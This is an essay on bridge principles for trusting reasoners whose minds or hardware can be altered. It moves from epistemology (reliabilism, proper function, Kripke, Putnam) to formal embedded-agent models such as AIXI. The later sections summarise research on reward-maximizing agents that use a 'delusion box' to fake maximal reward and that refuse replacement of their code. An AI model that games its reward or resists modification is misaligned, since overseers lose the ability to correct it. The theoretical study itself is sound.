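A colleague on the ground can check the pilot's sum because both know what a correct answer would be. To check a whole brain or computer the same way, someone would first have to decide which of its physical events count as good reasoning. The earlier discount formulas used s, the probability that a belief is sound, without specifying this.

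A reader of *Reflective Bayesianism* objected to Demski that a radical probabilist trusts a certain sequence of credences, but her theory doesn't explain where they come from. She can fill in her virtuous epistemic process however she likes. If she denies that it is identical to any particular physical process, the reader argued, that leaves "a big questionmark for bridging laws". She also can't check whether a bookmaker could exploit the process unless she can identify which future credences belong to it.

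Demski replied that logical induction solves the problem, because a logical inductor's later credences come from a definite algorithm that it learns to trust. The reader had doubts about this too. A logical inductor can study its own program and find that the program gives good results, but it would learn to trust any other logical inductor in the same way, and it doesn't know that this program is its own or that a machine is running it. Demski agreed that this was a philosophical problem but thought it reasonable to set it aside for now.

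The question of what links reasoning to a physical mechanism is harder to set aside once hardware can fail because, as Demski accepts, the inductor's trust covers its program but not the computer running it. The algorithm determines which credences to trust but not which electrical states express them, so formal agents need hypotheses connecting those states to credences.

A satisfactory bridge principle would do four things:

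1. It would pick out the physical states that are the trusted process's next outputs.
2. It would distinguish a process that is malfunctioning from one that is correctly performing a different function.
3. It would distinguish influences that corrupt a reasoner from influences that inform her.
4. The agent could use it without assuming that she is reliable.

Another reader asked Demski how to tell corrupting influences from informative ones. People learn by talking, reading and observing nature, and a logical inductor learns from its theorem-prover. These are all physical influences from outside, just as a drug is, so a bridge principle can't classify every outside influence as corrupting.

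Six cases will help to test the candidates:

- The drug LSQ makes a woman 0.99 confident that she can fly.
- A night's sleep changes a person's brain, and often her opinions, without giving her new evidence.
- Caffeine helps a tired doctor to concentrate on a scan.
- A drug improves a forecaster's calibration, so that the things she considers 0.7 likely happen 70 per cent of the time.
- A cosmic ray flips a bit in a computer's memory.
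- A random alteration to someone's brain happens to make her a better reasoner.

Most people would trust a reasoner after sleep or coffee but distrust one affected by LSQ or the cosmic ray. The other two cases are less clear.

### Track records

One candidate is to trust whatever process usually gets things right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the modern version to Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?". Goldman's view, called process reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Such processes include perception, memory and good reasoning, but not wishful thinking or guesswork.

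Goldman wanted to define justification without terms like "rational" or "reasonable", so he defined it in terms of psychological states, causes and truth. His theory is therefore a natural starting point for a bridge principle, which also has to connect a causal description to an evaluation of reasoning.

He treated inference separately, because even perfect reasoning can give false conclusions if it starts from false beliefs. An inference passes his test if it usually leads from true beliefs to true conclusions, but its conclusion is justified only if the starting beliefs were also justified. Suppose the woman on LSQ believes she can fly and infers that she doesn't need a plane ticket. Even if her inference is faultless, her conclusion is unjustified because her belief that she can fly is unjustified.

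A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so reliabilists need another standard for credences. Jeff Dunn proposed calibration. Richard Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018), objects that calibration is too easy to achieve. Someone who assigns 0.5 to every proposition and to its negation is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of those propositions are true. In a similar example from Demski, a person who watches the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and always considers the next digit equally likely to be 0 or 1 is perfectly calibrated, even though she has missed an obvious pattern.

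Pettigrew therefore evaluates a process by the accuracy it can be expected to achieve. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, develops a related proposal. Beddor scores a way of updating by the average accuracy of the credences it produces across situations relevantly similar to the agent's:

R = (1/N) Σ accuracy in situation w,

where the sum runs over the N situations. One measure of accuracy is 1 minus the squared distance from the truth.

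This standard can distinguish between two drugs that both make a forecaster perfectly calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Before taking either drug, she always puts the chance of rain at 0.9 or 0.1, and the outcome she favours happens 70 per cent of the time. Her average accuracy is 1 − (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81), or 0.75. One drug moves her forecasts to 0.7 and 0.3, which raises her average accuracy to 0.79. The other makes her say 0.5 every day, which leaves her average accuracy at 0.75, but her forecasts no longer help her decide when to carry an umbrella.

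The scores also help to distinguish informative influences from corrupting ones. In Beddor's example, it is raining in half of the relevant situations, and how things look through the window is right 90 per cent of the time. Someone who ignores the window and keeps her credence in rain at 0.5 scores 0.75. If she moves to 0.9 when it looks rainy and to 0.1 when it doesn't, she scores 0.91, so the light from the window is informative. LSQ is corrupting because it lowers a person's score on whether she can fly from nearly 1 to about 0.02.

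### Which process is it?

To score a process for reliability, we have to decide which process to score. Goldman anticipated this difficulty, known as the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman developed it in 1998. In their example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process he uses can be described as perception, as vision, or as visual recognition of maples on sunny afternoons, and each of these may have a different reliability.

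The same problem affects the pilot. Suppose hypoxia impairs half of all pilots at her altitude, but not her. Trained pilots' long calculations are usually correct, but at this altitude they are correct only half the time. If we count only the pilots at this altitude whom hypoxia hasn't impaired, their long calculations are usually correct. Her calculation belongs to all three types, so its reliability depends on how we describe it.

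Conee and Feldman insist that reliabilists choose the type of process by a principled rule, since anyone can pick descriptions case by case to get the verdicts they want. The rule must also give plausible results and stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. Choosing "reasoning while unimpaired" would therefore be unprincipled unless we could define impairment independently.

Jack Lyons uses psychology to identify the process that formed a belief. His rule picks out the algorithms that contributed to the belief, together with the values of any variables that affect them in a lawlike way. When Smith sees a tree, the lighting counts but his green socks don't, because they play no part in his seeing it. The oxygen in the pilot's blood and the caffeine in the doctor's would presumably count too. A single cosmic ray striking a computer is harder to classify, because we could describe the computer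 afterward as running its old algorithm badly or a new one perfectly. We have to choose between these descriptions before we can use Lyons's rule to assign a reliability.

Juan Comesaña identifies the process by the ground on which a person bases her belief. Pettigrew adapts this to credences. He holds that a credence of x in A, based on ground g, is justified if the objective probability of A, given that the person has g, is about x. His view gives the right result for LSQ, because no ground the woman has makes it 0.99 likely that she can fly.

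But it can be hard to say what a person's credence is based on. Suppose the tailor glimpses her cloth just as a pill takes effect, and either alone would have raised her credence that it is green to 0.7. Her credence is justified if she based it on the glimpse, but perhaps not if the pill produced it. To tell which happened, we need to know which causes in her brain count as basing a credence on evidence. Comesaña replies that every theory of justification needs some account of basing, so reliabilists may use one too. That is a fair answer to rival theories, but it leaves part of the bridge principle unexplained.

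Others appeal to the way people ordinarily classify processes. In one of Eleanor Rosch's experiments, at least 530 of 540 responses named an object with the same mid-level word, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". Erik Olsson suggests that people would agree similarly about how someone formed a belief. Martin Jönsson tested this by showing people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and found that viewers tended to choose the same verbs to describe how the characters did so. The viewers' estimates of how reliable the processes were also matched their judgments about whether the beliefs were justified. This is some evidence that people share a classification of familiar processes, but it helps less with a new drug or a rewritten program, because people don't have an ordinary word for it yet.

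### Where and when to measure reliability

Reliability also depends on when we measure it. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts have improved, so believing them is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. This dependence on timing is a serious problem when a process may be altered. A woman's judgments about what her body can do may be excellent over her whole life but terrible tomorrow, when she is on LSQ. If we average over too long a period, tomorrow's bad judgments barely affect her measured reliability.

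Whether a process counts as reliable also depends on the surroundings in which it is judged. Beddor imagines Ira, who is certain that the moon is made of green cheese. A benevolent demon then changes the world to make Ira's strange opinions true, and would do the same in all similar situations. Reliabilists can accept that Ira is justified, or they can measure reliability only under normal conditions, without demons. Beddor leaves both options open.

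Laurence BonJour's case of Norman the clairvoyant is closer to a lucky alteration. Norman has a perfectly reliable power to sense distant events but no reason to think he has it. The power makes him believe that the president is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, although a reliable process produced it. Lyons suggests picturing Norman's power as the result of something like radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank. He also requires that beliefs not based on inference come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. This requirement excludes the lucky alteration because of its history, not its track record.

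Beddor's account also has trouble with alterations. He suggests that a way of forming credences is reliable enough if it scores as high as any the agent can use. This is reasonable for people with ordinary limitations, who can't always conditionalize. But a woman on LSQ may be unable to stop believing that she can fly. If we count only the abilities she has while drugged, she can't do any better, so her way of forming the belief counts as reliable enough. We could count the abilities she would have without the drug, but that assumes the distinction between her own reasoning and the drug's effects, which the bridge principle was meant to explain.

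### Proper function

A second candidate is to trust a mind that works as it was meant to. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Alvin Plantinga gave an account of warrant, enough of which makes a true belief knowledge. On his account, a belief has warrant if it comes from faculties working properly in an environment like the one they were designed for. The relevant part of their design must also aim at true beliefs and be good at producing them. Plantinga believed that God designed human faculties, but other philosophers replace the designer with evolution. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts.

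This candidate identifies malfunctions well. A heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping, so it is defective. Likewise, LSQ stops a woman's faculties from performing their function, while sleep is part of how they normally work. If an engineer's specification requires a memory cell to hold its value until the program changes it, a cosmic ray that flips the bit causes a malfunction, even if the result happens to be useful.

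Caffeine is harder to classify. It blocks a signal that builds up in the brain during waking hours and makes people sleepy. The doctor's coffee therefore interferes with a mechanism that is working properly, even though it helps her read the scan.

The calibration drug raises a similar problem. Plantinga accepts that some faculties serve purposes other than truth, such as making a seriously ill person more optimistic about recovery than the statistics justify. If the forecaster's overconfidence has a purpose like this, her faculties are working properly but her forecasts lack warrant, because that part of the design doesn't aim at truth. The drug might improve her forecasts by disrupting that design. A defender of proper function would have to count the chemist's intentions as a new design to approve of the drug.

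The best-known objection to making function depend on history uses a thought experiment by Donald Davidson (1987). Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. Nobody designed this Swampman, and he has no ancestors whose success could explain his faculties. On that view, he has no proper functions and his beliefs have no warrant, even though he would answer every question just as Davidson would have. Critics of Plantinga find this implausible. A person whose reasoning improves after a random alteration is a milder case, since on the same view her new habits have no function, however well they serve her.

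Defenders can accept this verdict for the day of the lightning and say the new habits could acquire a function later, if she kept them because they worked. But then two people with identical brains, reasoning identically about the same evidence, could deserve different amounts of trust only because their pasts differ. That would be reasonable if we knew only the origin of their reasoning, but it is harder to defend once we have tested both people and found them equally accurate.

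### Seat, shape and situation

Ernest Sosa divides a competence into three parts. A good driver has an underlying skill, which Sosa calls the seat of the competence and which she keeps even while asleep. She also needs to be in good shape, such as awake and sober, and in a suitable situation, such as on a dry road. If any part is missing, she can't drive well at that moment, but she stops being a good driver only if she loses the seat.

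This helps identify what an alteration has damaged and how to repair it. Thin air makes the pilot's situation bad, which puts her in bad shape, but she hasn't lost the ability to calculate, so she needs oxygen rather than retraining. A dose of LSQ that wears off overnight probably affects only a person's shape, while one that changed her permanently would damage the seat. A computer has similar parts. If a cosmic ray corrupts a number in working memory, restarting the machine may be enough, but if it corrupts the stored program, someone has to install a clean copy.

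Sosa's scheme accounts for sleep and caffeine, because both can restore a tired person to good shape. It also allows Swampman to be competent from his first moment, since he has the same skills Davidson had. But we still need to know what counts as a skill and which shapes and situations are suitable. Sosa treats a competence as a disposition to succeed, which for beliefs means believing the truth, so we have to go back to track records to identify the skills.

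He also lets a community's interests determine which conditions matter. People care whether a driver can handle rain but not whether she can drive during an earthquake. A community could treat the forecaster's calibration drug as something that puts her in good shape, like glasses, or it could insist that her real competence is what she can do without the drug. The choice doesn't change what happens in her brain or how accurate her forecasts are.

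### What the earlier self would endorse

The last candidate uses the agent's own judgment. *Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes the reasoning a person uses from the reasoning she endorses. For example, a mathematician who works in standard set theory believes that it is consistent, although the theory can't prove this. An agent that conditionalizes may likewise prefer to become one that started with better-informed credences. So an agent can endorse a change that doesn't follow its current rules.

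On this view, a later belief is sound if the earlier self would have endorsed how it was formed. The earlier self must judge the method without knowing the conclusion. Otherwise she could accept only conclusions she already agreed with and would never learn anything.

Most people would endorse sleep and coffee and refuse LSQ. The forecaster would accept the calibration drug if she trusted the trials showing that it made people more accurate. A sensible person would refuse a random alteration to her brain, because most such changes do harm. If one happened to improve her reasoning, she still wouldn't have endorsed it, though she might later be glad it was made without her consent.

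This is close to Jeffrey and Spohn's approach, which lets the person decide which changes are reasonable, and it has the same weakness. Ira would endorse a pill that protected his belief that the moon is made of green cheese, and he might refuse an astronomy lesson. Jill got her standards from a treatment in infancy, so she has no earlier self whose judgment would be worth consulting.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a woman's standards of evidence become slightly looser each day, and each evening she approves of how she will reason the next day. After a year, she may reason in a way she would have rejected at the start. The principle gives no reason to rely on the approval she gave yesterday rather than the judgment she would have made a year ago.

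Endorsement also doesn't specify any physical states. The woman endorses "another week of careful thought", but she has no list of the brain events that would count as careful thought. To write that list, we need one of the other candidates.

The table shows how each candidate treats the six cases:

| | Track record | Proper function | Seat, shape and situation | Earlier self's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
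| LSQ | Distrust | Distrust | Distrust | Distrust |
| Sleep | Trust | Trust | Trust | Trust |
| Caffeine | Trust if accuracy improves | Unclear | Trust if accuracy improves | Trust |
| Calibration drug | Trust if accuracy improves | Distrust, unless the chemist's design counts | Depends on the community's standards | Trust if the trials convince her |
| Flipped bit | Usually distrust | Distrust | Distrust | Distrust |
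| Lucky random alteration | Trust the new habits, but not random changes in general | Distrust | Trust | Distrust beforehand |

The candidate principles agree on LSQ and sleep, which few people find puzzling. They differ on the calibration drug and the lucky alteration, where we most need a principle. An agent can reasonably use different principles for different purposes. Before a change whose effects she doesn't know, she can judge it only by its type, and she should refuse random alterations. Once someone else has tested the altered process, its accuracy is better evidence than how it came about.

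### A malfunction or a different function

Most of these verdicts assume that we know what the reasoner is trying to compute. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) shows how hard this assumption is to justify. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a function Kripke calls quus, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 correct and 5 wrong.

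A natural reply is that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose the pilot forgets to carry when she is short of oxygen, so she reliably says that 27 + 35 is 52. If her dispositions determine which function she is computing, then she is correctly computing a function that resembles addition without carrying, and her answer isn't a mistake.

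If we say instead that what counts is how she would answer under ideal conditions, with plenty of oxygen and no fatigue, we already assume that she is supposed to be adding. Conditions are ideal only for some purpose, and thin air would be ideal if she were supposed to compute the function without carrying.

Checking whether an agent's past answers were true doesn't avoid the problem, because we have to know what her symbols mean before we can count her errors. For example, "27 + 35 = 52" is false if "+" means addition, but true if it means adding each column without carrying.

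Kripke applies the same argument to machines. A machine's parts can melt or slip, and whether this counts as a malfunction depends on what its designer intended. If an engineer builds a device that uses cosmic rays to generate random numbers, the device is working properly when a ray flips a bit in its memory. The same flip in a calculator would be a fault, even if the two memory cells are physically identical.

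Ruth Millikan answers Kripke with an account of function based on evolutionary history, which resembles the proper-function candidate. It allows for error because a creature can fail to perform its function. Natural selection gives eyes and hearts fairly clear functions, but it is less obvious that it could favour addition over quus, since the two differ only for numbers that may never have mattered to anyone's ancestors. For computers, a written specification distinguishes the two more clearly, but a reader must still interpret its symbols correctly, and Kripke's sceptic can also ask what makes that interpretation correct.

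### When a machine runs a program

If the trusted process is a program, a bridge principle could require the agent's hardware to be running it. But Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton without inputs or outputs, which is a simple kind of program.

Putnam imagines an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, each minute for seven minutes, in the order ABABABA. A rock's exact physical condition keeps changing slightly and, on his assumptions, never repeats. We can use the label "A" for any condition the rock is in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" for any condition during the others. Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the program requires.

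If we could choose labels this freely, a bridge principle would be worthless. Whatever LSQ did to a woman's brain, some labelling would make the result count as the careful reasoning she trusted. A flipped bit would never count as a fault either, because we could change the labels afterward.

David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that running a program involves more than passing through the right sequence of states once. The system must also be one that *would* have behaved correctly if it had been in other states or received other inputs. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock did, so they give no reason to expect that it would have followed the program if it had started in a different condition.

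Chalmers found that this wasn't quite enough, because a rock containing a clock and a dial with many settings could still meet the condition for a simple automaton. He therefore required the parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, with the right causal connections between them, an organisation that an ordinary rock lacks. For example, a computer that adds two stored numbers has one region for each number, and changing either region changes the sum.

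Chalmers's account makes it largely objective whether a machine runs a given program, so it does much to identify the physical states that are the program's outputs. It doesn't determine which program the machine *ought* to run. After a virus rewrites the code, the machine may satisfy all of the account's conditions for running the new program. A machine that a cosmic ray could strike also won't follow its original program in every possible circumstance. We have to exclude some circumstances as abnormal, and the machine's causal organisation alone doesn't determine which.

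The candidates work better together. An engineer can endorse a program, write down in advance how voltages represent its symbols, and then use something like Chalmers's conditions to check whether the machine runs it. Because the representation is fixed beforehand, nobody can excuse a fault by reinterpreting the voltages. Nobody can yet do this for a person, because nobody has written down the program she trusts.

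### Checking without assuming the answer

Even a correct bridge principle might not help the agent it describes, just as the right-reason view didn't help the pilot. The woman who suspects she took a pill last night can't follow the advice "trust reliable processes" until she knows whether her own process is reliable.

William Alston examined this difficulty in "Epistemic Circularity" (1986). Suppose someone tries to show that her senses are reliable by listing occasions when they were right, such as when she saw a cup on the table and there was a cup there. She had to rely on her senses to know that there was a cup. She therefore has to take her conclusion for granted in practice, even though the argument isn't circular in the usual logical sense, because the conclusion isn't one of her premises.

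Alston argued that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if the agent's senses are in fact reliable. However, someone who trusts a crystal ball could give an argument of the same form, using the ball to confirm its own predictions. The agent therefore can't use her argument to find out whether her senses are reliable.

Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, which Beddor retells, turns this into an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it. On Monday it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was accurate on Monday. She does the same every day until Friday, and on Saturday she concludes that the gauge is reliable. This is bootstrapping, as in Horowitz's case of the ten calculations. Eyesight, a good gauge and induction are all reliable, so each step seems justified under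 reliabilism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem arises for any theory that lets people trust a source before they have reason to think it reliable. James Van Cleve has argued that theories that forbid this may lead to widespread scepticism. Several philosophers therefore try to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's method without forbidding such trust. Some say that her investigation could never have counted against the gauge. Jonathan Weisberg says that she supports the gauge with beliefs about the tank that came from the gauge itself.

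Beddor derives Weisberg's diagnosis from conditionalization. On Saturday, Roxanne's credence that the gauge is reliable should equal the credence she had the previous Sunday that it is reliable, conditional on the five readings. Her beliefs about the tank add no further evidence, because she got them from the readings.

The readings can even be evidence that the gauge is broken. Suppose Roxanne begins 0.9 confident that it works perfectly, and thinks that otherwise it is stuck on "full". Each day the tank is independently equally likely to be full or not. A working gauge has a 1/32 chance of reading "full" five days in a row, while a stuck one is certain to. After five such readings, her odds that the gauge works fall from 9:1 to 9:32, a credence of about 0.22, whereas bootstrapping would have made her more confident.

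This rule works well for someone whose credences were sound on Sunday. But if someone altered her conditional credences during the week, she would apply the rule to the wrong credences. Beddor notes a similar problem for Ira if he also starts out with credences that work against induction, so that each green emerald makes him less confident that the next will be green. Ira would then wrongly expect conditionalizing with these credences to be the most reliable way to update.

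Conditionalization also doesn't explain every case where someone should heed a warning. In Beddor's example, Art sees a blue sculpture, and a curator mistakenly tells him that it is white but under blue light. Art's eyesight is reliable, so simple reliabilism implies that he may ignore her. Beddor replies that if Art ignores her, he fails to conditionalize, because his earlier credence that the sculpture was blue, given such a warning, would have been low. This reply works because the warning is about the lighting, but it doesn't apply to Christensen's scientist with the drugged coffee, whose earlier conditional credences wouldn't make her cautious.

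No principle can meet the strictest demand for usability, because an agent who assumes nothing about her own reliability can't apply any principle. But an agent can still use independent checks, like the pilot's call to the ground. Before taking a pill that might affect her arithmetic, a woman could seal the answers to a set of sums in an envelope, then redo the sums afterward and compare. She would have to trust her eyes and her memory of sealing the envelope, but not her arithmetic, and she could fail the test.

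Computers allow a more systematic version of this. In an imagined dialogue by Demski, a traditional Bayesian proposes handling hardware faults outside the agent's reasoning, by repeating each computation on separate machines. Suppose three machines each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a wrong answer, and the agent accepts an answer only when at least two agree. The chance that two or more are wrong is then about three in a million, and the agent doesn't need to know in advance which machine to trust.

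Demski's imaginary Jeffrey replies that the error-checking must then be part of the rational machinery. A bridge principle for the agent would have to cover the circuit that compares the three answers as well as the machines that produce them. If someone installs the same altered program on all three machines, they will always agree on its wrong answers.

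## Formal models of reasoners that their environment can rewrite

The standard mathematical model of an agent rules out such tampering by assuming that the world can't reach any part of the agent's reasoning.

In that model, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends out an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent's memory is the complete record of both. The best-known version is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and rejects any that fail to match its observations. Leaving out a factor that discounts later steps, the value it gives to action a after history h is

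V(h, a) = Σ P(o | h, a) [u(h′) + max V(h′, a′)].

The sum is over the possible next observations o, and the maximum is over the agent's next action a′. h′ is the history with a and o added, and u(h′) is how good that history is.

An alteration would have to affect either the history h or the "max", and the formula can't represent either change. It treats h as what really happened and every later action as chosen by this same calculation. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that turn actions into observations, so none of them can describe a change in how the agent chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating her.

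AIXI can learn to predict messages announcing that engineers will rewrite its program at noon, but it will still plan its afternoon as if it were going to make every decision itself. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, conclude that AIXI can't predict changes to its own code even in principle. They think the same is true of the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Outsiders could submit new code to a Gödel machine for approval, but a drug would change a reasoner without its approval.

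AIXI also has trouble with worlds that contain agents like itself. It considers only environments that are, roughly speaking, computable, and AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI would therefore not be among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter favour a repair that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. With this oracle, AIXI can include agents like itself in its hypotheses, but it still needs unlimited computing power.

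### When the world can rewrite the code

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed these assumptions one at a time. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), the agent can change its own code, while the environment can only read it. In one of their thought experiments, the Simpleton Gambit, an agent is offered an enormous reward for making itself unable to do anything but a default action afterward (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*). An agent that maximizes reward should accept a genuine offer, but if it is mistaken about the offer, it gives up all its later choices for nothing.

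A second paper from 2011, by Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also lets the environment write the code. At each step, the environment returns an observation o and a program c, which will choose the agent's next action. The value of an action becomes

V(h, a) = Σ P(o, c | h, a) [u(h′) + V(h′, c(h′))].

Here c(h′), the action the new program would choose, replaces the best action. The agent can therefore foresee that an altered successor will choose badly, and it judges the results by its present standards.

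Ring and Orseau also give their agents a delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. An agent that maximizes reward will use the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start by the time its credence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5. Agents that pursue a goal defined by their observations, or that try to predict their observations correctly, will use the box too. A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, avoids relying on the box because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

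Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that can give itself the maximum reward behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its original code, because it can lose reward only if that code is replaced. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, in a case where the only possible replacement is a program that always does the same useless thing. An agent with only that aim would also refuse improvements to its code, like the person in the first section who refuses both the pill and the week of thought.

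The agent may also stop learning. Suppose an environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks the deletion is likely enough, it will never take that action again, so it won't find out whether the danger has passed.

Most of these results are informal arguments, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge. The model also exposes only the program's text to the environment. The program runs on an infinitely fast external device that the environment cannot damage.

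### When the world can rewrite the memory

In Orseau and Ring's next model, from *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), the environment cannot change the agent's code but writes the agent's entire memory at every step. A memory is true if it grows by one action and one observation per step and its earlier entries never change, and counterfeit otherwise.

The agent can detect some tampering by rerunning its own program on the recorded observations and checking that it chooses the recorded actions. But an environment can easily evade this check. Suppose that after every ten steps the environment deletes the last five from the agent's memory and changes the last observation that remains. The check still passes, because the agent really took each remaining action in response to the observations recorded before it, and it hasn't yet responded to the changed one. After 1,000 steps, the environment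 has altered the memory 100 times and the agent remembers only about 500 steps.

A reliable watch would reveal steps missing from an agent's record, but Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can still fool a reward-maximizing or prediction-seeking agent without limit, because these agents become predictable in some environments. The environment can compute what the agent would have done in a world that always displays 0 and in one that always displays 1, then switch between the two complete records. A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool because forging its record requires predicting its actions. They argue that if the environment could always do so, the agent would never test some hypotheses about the environment, but a knowledge-seeking agent eventually tests them all. They conclude that an environment can fool such an agent only finitely many times, although they haven't ruled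 out that some simple transformation could turn a true record into a false but consistent one.

Encrypting the memory works only in environments that let the agent write to its memory, so it isn't a general solution. Acting at random can help. For example, an environment could reset the agent's memory to the same state after every unrewarded step, and reward only actions that differ from the one the agent took at the second step. An agent that always responds to the same memory with the same action would never get a reward, while one that chose between two actions with equal probability would be rewarded about half the time. But acting at random makes the first check harder to use, because the agent's program could have produced many different records.

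Orseau and Ring also consider an agent that knows its memory may be false and doesn't know how many steps have passed. The agent has to work out which environments would produce its current memory, and how often. They propose giving more weight to simpler environments and to earlier steps, but suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

In a more recent approach, the agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI and treat its actions as if an adversary had chosen them, a natural worst case for an agent that may have been altered. They prove that joint AIXI can then fail to learn even an environment that returns each action as the next observation. Rescaling its predictions to add up to 1 fixes the problem in environments without randomness. It is not known whether joint AIXI would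 ever choose the actions that cause this failure on its own. A related design, Self-AIXI, is also uncertain about its own policy, but it treats the policy and the environment as independent, so it doesn't account for environments that rewrite the policy.

### When the world runs the reasoner

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes the outside device as well, so that the environment carries out all of the agent's reasoning. One example uses a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, like Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells and succeeds as long as a pattern called its heart survives. Moving patterns from outside the square can destroy the heart, so a good initial arrangement must avoid them.

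This model can represent any alteration, but it doesn't distinguish alterations from ordinary steps of reasoning, because the same rules govern both. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between the agent and its environment may soon disappear. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent. It describes the agent by the string of its inputs and outputs. This gives a way to measure the agent's capabilities, but no standard for judging what it should have done.

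Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, add a safeguard to a similar model. Their agent approves a change to itself only if it can find a suitable proof about it. They warn that if the agent's proof system is too weak, the agent will reject obvious improvements, and if it is too strong, the system may be inconsistent and the agent may approve disastrous changes. This is again the difficulty with Löb's theorem. The safeguard also applies only to changes that the agent gets to approve.

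### Bridge hypotheses

In 2013 Rob Bensinger proposed that an agent should have explicit hypotheses about how its inner states correspond to physical ones. A physical theory might specify where every particle is, but a robot also needs a bridge hypothesis about which particles make up its camera and which of its inner signals comes from which pixel. The robot can assign credences to combinations of a physical theory and a bridge hypothesis, and conditionalize on its inner states as they occur.

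Bridge hypotheses let the agent represent an alteration. One might be that a memory bit reads 1 exactly when a certain voltage is high, and another might be the same except that a cosmic ray sometimes changes the reading. The proposal covers what the agent's hypotheses should contain, but the agent still needs a way to assign their starting credences.

If the agent favours simple hypotheses, as AIXI does, each extra bit needed to describe a bridge halves its starting weight. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), suspect that the bridge would take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. They add that a bridge to a robot's computer is about as hard to specify as one to a clump of dust in space. The agent would therefore start out considering itself about as likely to be the dust as the computer, and would need a lot of data to learn otherwise.

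Some events, such as "all my pixels are black", are also easy to describe from the agent's point of view but complicated to describe physically. A hypothesis on which the laws of physics change whenever this happens is only slightly longer than one on which they don't, so the agent would take seriously the possibility that throwing a towel over its camera changes physics. One reply is that the agent will learn the right bridge after a limited number of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that, for practical algorithms, the data needed can grow much faster than the length of the hypothesis, and that even rare mistakes can be serious.

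### Which computations is the world running?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel replace the agent's separate bridge hypotheses with a single mathematical operation, the bridge transform. It takes a hypothesis about physics and computation and computes which computations the physical world is running under that hypothesis.

Suppose a program will output either 0 or 1, the agent doesn't know which, and a screen displays 1. On the first hypothesis, the screen displays the program's output. If we keep the screen fixed and imagine that the output is 0, we contradict the hypothesis. The screen therefore carries information about the output, and the transform counts the program as running. On the second hypothesis, the screen displays 1 whatever the program outputs. We can imagine that the output is 0 without contradiction, so nothing requires the program to be running.

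In symbols, let y be a complete list of what every program outputs and x a physical state. The transform adds a set α, which contains the lists that the physical facts leave open. If a hypothesis says only which pairs (y, x) are possible, the transform permits a combination (α, y, x) when

- y is in α, and
- every list y′ in α forms a possible pair with x.

On the first hypothesis about the screen, the possible pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If x is 1, α can't be {0, 1}, because (0, 1) isn't a possible pair. α must be {1}, so the physical facts settle the output. On the second hypothesis, the possible pairs are (0, 1) and (1, 1), so α can be {0, 1}.

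The agent must not have an exact credence about the output. If the second hypothesis gave 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each, hypothetically changing every 1 to a 0 would make 0 certain, which contradicts the hypothesis. The transform would then count the program as running even though the screen doesn't depend on it. In comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy explains that with ordinary probabilities the transform counts more or less every program as always running. The theory therefore uses infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent can have a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case.

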